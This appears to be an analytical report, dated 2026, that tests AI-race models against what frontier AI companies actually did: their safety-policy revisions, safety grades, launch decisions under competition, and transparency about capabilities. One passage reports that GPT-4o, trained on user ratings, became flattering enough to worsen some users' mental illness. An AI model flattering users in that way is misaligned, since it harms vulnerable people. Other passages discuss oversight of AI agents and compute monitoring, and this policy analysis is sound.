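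OpenAI has made a similar promise, to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. Chan reported that the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI in their letter to keep that promise.

A company that commits to inspection before its rivals do is not behaving like a team in the original model. But giving access is a small burden until an evaluator finds something that delays a release, and it is too early to know what either company would do then.

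### Rules that mention rivals

In 2022 none of the leading developers had published a framework for deciding when an AI model was too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, hoping that rivals would copy it in a "race to the top". In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company also says the policy made it build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The original model would not have predicted that rivals would adopt similar frameworks, because it leaves out the customers, regulators and journalists who may reward a company for matching a rival's precautions.

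Two later changes are much closer to the model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a passage on what it would do if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Having "rigorously" confirmed that this had happened, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it required of itself. It set three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
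- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported critics' objections to the passage and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

A race to the bottom happens when companies lower their safety levels because rivals have lowered theirs. A team in the model cuts precautions to win, but OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unguarded system is on the market. A terrorist who is refused by one chatbot can turn to the other. That argument would hold even for a company that did not care about winning.

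The third condition also limits how far safety standards can fall. Two companies that both follow this rule cannot lower each other's standards, because neither may drop below the other. The decline has to start with a third company that has no such rule, and from then on the least careful developer's standards become the minimum for everyone else. The passage permits OpenAI to lower its standards, but it is not evidence that the company has done so.

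Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay release if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant the policy has had. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

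The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasoning similar to that in papers on race models. It describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

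In its February post, Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It said that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company alone, such as security against the most capable government hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently out of reach. A company without competitors would also have faced the problems with tests and safeguards.

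### What did Anthropic promise instead?

The remaining promises depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" |
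| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise closely resembles the original model's result for public information, in which a leader also takes complete precautions only if it is far enough ahead. The second resembles the conditional developers in Han and colleagues' simulations, who act safely as long as their rivals do. In the third, Anthropic adopts precautions that impose little burden, which fits the prediction that competitive teams keep the safeguards that barely slow them down.

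None of the three covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is the most dangerous case in the models and arguably the closest to the 2026 market. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but it no longer promises to.

This changes what the company says it will do about future models. Its record on present models looks better. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards its policy required for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and it found the cost reasonable. It expects the safeguards for more powerful models to cost far more, and it no longer promises to adopt those on its own.

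Other revisions had no visible link to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time for good testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated the new safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that such thefts would add little to the dangers in question. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, saying that the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. Each change may have had a commercial motive, but the stated reasons don't suggest one.

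### What do independent scorecards show?

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety since December 2024. In the first index, Anthropic received a C, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) received D+ or lower, with an F for Meta. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

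| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The four top-ranked companies all have higher grades than in 2024, but since the winter edition, four companies' grades have dropped and only Meta's has improved. Some of those drops may mean little, because OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and the institute had added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, that could lower a company's grade even if its testing hadn't changed.

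The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors did. At the same time, most of the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

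The panel is independent of the companies but hardly neutral about the dangers of AI. One member, David Krueger, founded an organisation that aims to stop the development of superintelligence. Another, Robert Trager, co-developed several of the race models in the previous section. The panel's grades are expert opinions about safety practices, and are weak evidence of how likely any company is to cause a disaster.

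The leading companies get the best safety grades, and most of those behind get the worst. The original model produces this pattern when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the greatest risks. But the leaders also have more money for safety staff, and the three Chinese companies in the lower half work under different rules. The institute attributes much of the Chinese companies' scores to regulation in China and little to their own efforts.

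### Is safety work shrinking or falling behind?

Most of the evidence suggests that safety work has grown, but more slowly than AI's capabilities. Companies now have safety frameworks, filters and longer reports that did not exist in 2022, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access. The clearest reductions are in the time OpenAI gave testers in 2024 and 2025 and in promises to pause development even if rivals continue.

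A company's precautions can improve while its AI becomes more dangerous, but the original model can't show this because it uses a single safety level. Suppose a company's AI would carry a 4% risk of disaster without safeguards, and its safeguards remove half of that risk, leaving 2%. If its next AI would carry a 20% risk without safeguards, and better safeguards remove three quarters of it, 5% remains.

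Anthropic describes a similar problem in its work on biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Anthropic supported a long trial to find out whether the models help people in a laboratory, but more powerful models are available before such studies produce results. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

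Fudenberg and Koh's model fits this pattern better than the original model does, because the danger in it comes from capabilities getting ahead of safety research. In their model, a company can contribute to a disaster just by continuing to race, even if it doesn't cut its safety budget.

### How much of this did rivals cause?

The strongest evidence that rivalry was a cause comes from the companies' own written statements. OpenAI's clause refers to other developers' safeguards, and Anthropic named competition as one of its reasons for dropping the pause promise. These statements may be self-serving, because a company that wants to drop an expensive promise looks better blaming careless rivals than blaming the expense. Both companies also had other reasons to revise their policies.

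The evidence that competition shortened safety testing comes mainly from what unnamed insiders told the Financial Times about OpenAI in 2025. The claim is plausible because the people closest to the work gave competition as the reason, but so is OpenAI's explanation that automation and new training methods changed the schedule, and both could be true. The evidence that rivals caused the late safety reports or the shortage of computing power is even weaker.

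The prediction was partly correct. Competition almost certainly led Anthropic to make weaker safety promises, and it probably led OpenAI to shorten some of its tests. The available record does not support the claim that competition reduced the industry's safety work as a whole, unless one counts extra work that companies might have done if they had been less rushed.

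## Did more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues predict that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exceptions occur only when teams cannot see one another's capabilities and either skill matters a great deal or the teams are barely hostile to one another. Neither exception fits the AI industry well, because anyone can test a released model, although companies keep their newest ones private. If the prediction holds, companies should have cut testing or safeguards as serious rivals appeared, and people inside them should have named those rivals as a reason.

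### How many companies are in the race?

A company counts here as a frontier developer if its best public model scores at least as high as the best one available six months earlier. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, so the rule can be applied from 2023 on. For example, the best score in June 2024 was 130.0, so a company needed at least that score to qualify at the end of 2024.

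| Date | Frontier developers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1 (judging by released chatbots) | OpenAI |
| End of 2023 | 1 | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | 6 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI |
| December 2026 | 6 or 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Amazon, probably Meta |

The last row relies on a different index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's was 177, which puts Amazon inside the limit by less than a week. Musk's xAI, renamed SpaceXAI and now part of his rocket company SpaceX, qualifies because its Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, one point below the record Anthropic had set in June (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). Meta's latest model does well on individual tests, but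 its place is less certain.

These counts are sensitive to the date and the cutoff. On 30 November 2024 the rule gives five companies, with Alibaba and Meta in place of DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI. At the start of August 2026 it gives four, because Google's best model fell half a point short of the cutoff, though Google was in first place twelve weeks later. Still, the large increase came in 2024, with no clear rise after that.

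The field looks more crowded when companies are measured against a fixed score. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies scoring above 50 on another index rose from two to six over six weeks in mid-2026. Any company that keeps improving will eventually pass a fixed score, so part of that increase is weak evidence of closer competition. But the leader's margin also shrank, from four points to one.

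### How close are the leading American companies?

In the public version of the original model, extra teams add danger by narrowing the gap between the two most capable teams. That gap averages a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five.

The real gap between the leading companies is small and changes quickly. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50 on a new version of its index, which combines nine tests. The next day Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), though only selected users could try the model. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI reached 62 on 17 November and Google 61 a day later. At OpenAI's pace of five points in about eleven weeks, the four-point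 gap between Anthropic and Google equals roughly two months of progress.

Other measures also show a close race. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's autumn model two points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's scale. The frontier moves about 14 points a year on that scale, so the lead is about seven weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites rankings in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In March, four American companies were within 25 rating points of one another in those rankings. The 22-point gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

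### Did testing shrink as the field grew?

OpenAI's testing times, described in the previous section, can be set beside the number of frontier developers at each launch.

| OpenAI model | Time for safety | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months of testing | One |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of tests for catastrophic risks | Two, and three the next day |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | Five |
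| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A 27-day delay for stronger protections | About four in early August |

The first three rows fit the prediction. GPT-4 had no equal for eleven and a half months. By the time of o3, OpenAI had four rivals within six months of the frontier, and insiders named xAI as a rival, which Musk had not yet announced when GPT-4 came out. They also named Meta, although its newest model was well behind at the time of o3. Companies evidently respond to the rivals they worry about, and a benchmark may not identify those rivals correctly.

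This evidence covers only one company and a handful of launches, and OpenAI's automation and faster release schedule would probably have shortened its tests somewhat even without competitors. The Astra delay is evidence against the prediction, as are the fuller safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google and Meta all published while the field was crowded. The prediction was partly right, since the arrival of rivals probably shortened some of OpenAI's tests, but there is no comparable evidence that safety work fell across the industry each time a competitor joined.

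### Was Anthropic's entry good for safety?

The model treats every new team alike, but Anthropic's founders thought a careful one could improve the race. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a middle way between not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic aimed to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so make safety something companies compete on.

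Most outside assessments have rated Anthropic's safety practice as stricter than the incumbents', and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic has also said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

But Anthropic also made the race closer. In February 2024, its Claude 3 Opus became the first model from a company other than OpenAI to match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scores. Google followed 75 days later, so without Anthropic, OpenAI's lead would have lasted about two and a half months longer. Anthropic took the lead that June and leads again now.

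One criticism of careful AI companies is that they still need customers, investors and models good enough to attract both, so they add to the pressure on other companies whatever their intentions. In Gan's economic model, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if a third lab joins the race, 57% if it enters but keeps to the coordinated pace, and 53% if it stays out. On those figures, replacing a careless third lab with a careful one lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, but adding a careful lab where there would otherwise be no third lab raises it by 4.

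It is hard to say which of these Anthropic did. Its founders came from OpenAI, so they may have weakened OpenAI as well as creating a new competitor. Gan's model also omits the example they were counting on Anthropic to set for other companies.

A less flattering explanation for why people who fear AI build it is that a firm may as well race if a catastrophe would hurt it anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* applies this point from Dziuda to executives who warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. A firm that reasons this way and a firm that enters to set a good example would both race while saying they were worried. They differ in whether they slow down when doing so hurts their own interests.

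Amodei now thinks that careful participation was not enough. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities. He maintains that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, Anthropic did less harm by speeding up AI development then than it would by doing so now. This argument is convenient for him but not obviously wrong, since much current safety research depends on models that can act on their own.

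### What did the other entrants do?

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. He said the company's purpose was to understand the universe, and argued that an AI curious about the world would want to keep humanity around. xAI's safety practice has been looser than that of the incumbents, judging by its F from the Future of Life Institute and its late report on Grok 4. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date", which compares them only with those of its own earlier models.

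Meta was already in the race when it set up a new laboratory in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In April 2026 the laboratory's first big model, Muse Spark, brought Meta to within five months of the frontier. Meta's safety grade rose slightly in the next edition of the institute's index, though it was still far below the leaders' grades. Meta therefore became more competitive without becoming visibly more careless.

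Former OpenAI leaders founded two smaller companies. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, to avoid the pressure of a product race. It has no product to examine, so outsiders cannot compare its precautions with those of other companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, introduced Thinking Machines in 2025, saying it would make AI easier to understand and adapt. Its best model of July 2026 was about nine months behind the frontier, and the institute has not graded it.

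Among the entrants that reached the frontier, one was stricter than the incumbents and one was looser. A count of teams doesn't capture that difference, which may matter more than the number.

### Do companies that are behind take more risks?

Several models suggest that competitors who are behind take more risks, and Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment weakly supports this. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades are also consistent with it, but they leave out Moonshot and Amazon, two of the companies closest behind the leaders.

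Release practices differ more clearly. Moonshot and Amazon let anyone download their best models, and can't withdraw or monitor them afterward. When OpenAI released downloadable models in August 2025, the better one was about eight months behind the frontier. Followers have a commercial reason to release their best models this way, because a free model can win users who would otherwise pay for a better one. The practice also lets independent researchers inspect the model, so it isn't simply a lower safety level.

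Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether companies took more risks when they were behind. Microsoft was far behind Google in search when it rushed out its Bing chatbot. OpenAI gave some testers only days with o3 just after Google had taken the lead, which OpenAI had held since September 2024. But OpenAI was narrowly ahead when it spent a week testing GPT-4o, and Google was late to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro even though the model had just taken first place. OpenAI also delayed Astra when it was slightly behind Anthropic.

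Anthropic's promises fit worst with the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind. In September 2023, when it was still five months from matching GPT-4, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when its best model was about a month of progress behind OpenAI's. This sequence fits the original model better, in which a closer race is more dangerous. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a promise about very powerful models constrains a company little until it is close to building one.

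The claim that followers are the most reckless fits the weaker companies' grades and release practices fairly well, but it doesn't fit the timing of the leaders' decisions, most of which came when the top companies were close together.

### Would fewer companies be safer?

Naudé and Dimitri expected rising costs to thin the field. Altman has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and in 2024 Amodei said models then in training cost nearer $1 billion. Some companies did fall behind. Mistral's lag behind the frontier grew from about six months in November 2024 to about sixteen months in April 2026. Stability AI, 01.AI and Baichuan had models among Epoch AI's scores for 2023, but none in the first seven months of 2026.

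Rich companies replaced earlier competitors. Amazon's best model was 21 months behind the frontier at the end of 2024, but Amazon, like Meta and SpaceXAI, could pay to catch up with money from its other businesses. Cost has changed which companies can compete but has not yet reduced the number at the front.

Mergers have not reduced the number of competitors either. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company, without buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it, because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The authority was more worried that investments linking the largest technology companies with AI developers could help a few firms use their control of computing power, data and distribution to shut out rivals. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete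 with it, so the six frontier developers are not all independent of one another.

A smaller field would have drawbacks for customers. During the eight days of launches in July 2026, OpenAI's model scored within a point of Anthropic's best and cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's. SpaceXAI's somewhat weaker model cost $0.31. A merged developer would have less reason to cut prices, and fewer outsiders would know enough to challenge its safety claims.

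Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some settings but not all. They also consider adding a government project as a competitor that puts safety before speed. In their model, such a project could make private companies more cautious, and UChicago News reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Anthropic also set out to be a careful entrant, but a government project would have no investors to repay.

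## Did knowing more about rivals make companies take more risks?

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information condition, the safest of the three in their model, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about their own models and about one another's. If the model is right, they will cut precautions when they learn that a rival is close and keep them when they learn that it is far away.

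### What can developers see now?

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, among them Jared Kaplan, found that loss falls in a regular way as computing power grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. A company could therefore train small models and use the trend to estimate a much bigger model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

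Scaling laws gave each company a better but incomplete idea of its own capability. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A scaling law also holds only for a given method, and a rival may find a better one. In 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe.

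Companies learn about their rivals from released models, which anyone can test, and from benchmarks and leaderboards. OpenAI's staff follow the LMArena leaderboard closely, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, and Altman told them in December 2025 that the company should top it.

How far apart rival models appear depends on who measures them. That month, OpenAI's new GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on the company's own benchmark of professional tasks, compared with 53.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On an outside coding index cited in *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, the two models tied at 62.

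### What did Google change after ChatGPT?

Google lowered some of its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review its AI strategy. According to a New York Times story of January 2023, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Google planned more than 20 new products that year and a version of its search engine with a chatbot.

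Google made accuracy and safety priorities for the search chatbot but set a lower bar for some other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output instead of preventing it. It also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. A Bloomberg investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch it.

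Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had told reviewers in December that they might have to compromise. Products still had to reach 100% of the company's standard on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. According to people familiar with the matter, she overruled her team's finding in March that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails.

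This is the best evidence for the prediction, because employees describe lower standards and name a rival's product as the cause. But it isn't clear that Google learned much about capability from ChatGPT. It already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that the New York Times thought could rival ChatGPT, and had let a small number of people try it. ChatGPT did show how many people wanted such a product. In the original model, the teams already know what winning is worth, so learning about demand cannot change their behaviour.

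Google's information was also out of date. OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 for months when ChatGPT came out, so Google was hurrying to match a model weaker than one OpenAI had already built.

Some of Google's problems began before it had a rival in chatbots. It had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot had still had too many problems, but that the company would probably have launched one a few months later anyway. By his account, competition brought the launch forward by months.

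### What did OpenAI change after Gemini 3?

Three years later OpenAI was the company under threat. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong benchmark results, and on 1 December Altman declared his own code red. He asked staff for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Platformer reported that he was also worried about customers. Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had levelled off.

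OpenAI put off advertising, shopping agents and a daily news digest to free people and computers for ChatGPT. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). OpenAI had been counting on several of the delayed projects to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's list of delayed work includes autonomous AI agents, which are arguably riskier than a better chatbot, so the pressure may have slowed some of the more dangerous work.

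There is no good evidence that the code red shortened safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after the previous version, but the model was probably finished before the code red began. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date. She also said the model was better on almost every measure of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance. These are the company's own claims, and they don't include how long the safety tests took.

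The more worrying change was in how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings. Schechner and colleagues write that an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' mental illness. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the problem. If he was wrong, the code red increased the risk in a way that can't be seen from testing times.

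*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) cites this code red as the predictable result of a race in which companies release models too early. OpenAI was clearly racing, but there is little evidence that it released a model too early. Altman also told staff that a forthcoming model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, so he declared the code red while believing that OpenAI had the better model. He seems to have been responding more to the loss of users than to a gap in capability.

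OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits the prediction less well. Simo described Anthropic's strength with business customers as another "code red", according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, and OpenAI moved resources into its coding tools. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Yet that month OpenAI, knowing it was behind, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested stronger safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports. But the break-in at Hugging Face had just made the consequences of carelessness much worse, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without a public failure.

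### What happens when a company learns it is far behind?

In the original model, a team that is far behind loses, and the leader can be careful and still win. Real companies can also leave the race. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, stopped building its own large models after a deal with Google in 2024. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that training them had become too expensive. That same year, the German company Aleph Alpha turned to helping businesses and governments use AI. In early 2025, the Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training the largest models and began building services on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's.

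These exits fit Naudé and Dimitri's argument that teams with little chance of winning will not pay to compete. It is harder to show that news about rivals caused the exits, because a small company could not have afforded the next generation of models even if its current models had been as good as the leaders'.

Some richer companies, including Meta and Amazon, responded to learning that they were far behind by spending more, while companies that could not afford to do so were discouraged. The exits did little to reduce the pressure on the leaders, because none of the companies that left had been close enough to threaten them.

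### What do companies still hide?

The best models inside the companies are stronger than the ones the public can test. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model succeeds at it half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for early 2026 as about 12 hours for the best public models and probably at least 16 for the best internal ones.

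That gap is well within the margin of error, because the estimate for public models could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. The gap is wider for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, at about an hour and a half for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies do not have this access to one another's internal models.

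Companies also hide their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Aidan Clark, a research executive at OpenAI, declined to tell reporters how the company had trained GPT-5.2. Google's progress in pretraining had surprised people who thought that stage offered almost no further gains, and Kahn mentions speculation that it surprised OpenAI too. Rivals can therefore see how good a released model is, but not how to match it or how much better the next one will be.

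The lag between building a model and releasing it makes it easier to cheat on an agreement to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest lag at which pacing can hold. In their earlier example, safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If the example's rates are yearly and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing can hold with a lag of up to a little over two months when the danger is 0.7. When the danger is 0.9, the limit rises to about seven months, because a more dangerous race is a worse punishment for cheating. These figures are only illustrative, since the inputs are invented.

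### Does transparency contradict the 2013 warning?

Armstrong and colleagues warned about rivals knowing each other's capabilities, but much of the recent case for transparency concerns safety practices and checking whether companies keep their agreements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

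The 2013 warning about capability information also applies to information about how much research AI performs. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival's research has sped up.

Information about oversight could instead lead teams to take fewer risks. A team may be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Credible evidence of the rival's precautions could build that trust, though evidence of carelessness could destroy it. The original model cannot capture this because its teams choose their safety levels without seeing anyone else's.

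Figures on computing power could help verify a slowdown. Qi finds that voluntary promises to delay can hold if companies can observe one another and detect cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the totals. In their example, pacing cuts the share of computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They concede that companies could cheat the basic scheme but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

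However, computing power may be a poor guide to capability. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough to build dangerous models.

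An outside evaluator can publish a judgement about risk while keeping the details from rivals, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

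Even the conclusions contained information about capability that every rival could read. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, write that a report suggesting AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's work raised fears of an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI soon published similar but less alarming evidence about its own research.

Some companies now share capability data on purpose. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, partly based on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data. The 2013 argument implies that this sharing makes the race between two close rivals more dangerous,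 while Fudenberg and Koh's implies that it makes the race easier to slow down. Which effect is larger depends on whether an agreement follows.

### How public is the race, and how decisive?

In 2026 the race is closest to the public-information condition, except that the information arrives late. A company knows roughly where its rivals stood when they last released a model, but has to guess what they have built since. As in 2013, nobody knows how much work remains before AI can do research without people.

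The evidence partly supports the prediction that companies take more risks when they know more about their rivals. Google accepted more risk after ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 mainly by sacrificing products, and its pause in August 2026 goes against the prediction. The record can't show whether public information is more dangerous than private information, because there has been no comparable race in which companies kept their capabilities secret.

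Decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins, looks low so far. Gemini 3 did less damage to ChatGPT than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, but through a longer period of strength in coding tools. Leads have also been brief. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's scale about a week after Fable came out. This is weaker evidence, because brief leads show only that the competitors are close.

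In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public information is less dangerous when decisiveness is low. This may be one reason OpenAI could respond to Gemini 3 by postponing advertisements. Decisiveness could rise if AI speeds up its own development so much that rivals cannot make up a lead of a few weeks. The leader would then have more to gain from keeping its best model to itself, and rivals would know less about how far behind they were.

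## How hostile are the companies to one another, and can they slow down together?

In the original model, enmity is how much a team minds a rival's safe success, where 1 means it minds that as much as a disaster. Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous. If the same is true among AI companies, they should take more risks against the rivals whose success they mind most, and should find it easier to slow down together when they mind each other's success less.

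### What counts as enmity?

A company can compete hard with a rival without much enmity in this sense. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT, and Altman called the campaign dishonest. That quarrel was over customers, and it is weak evidence of how either company would compare the other's success with a catastrophe.

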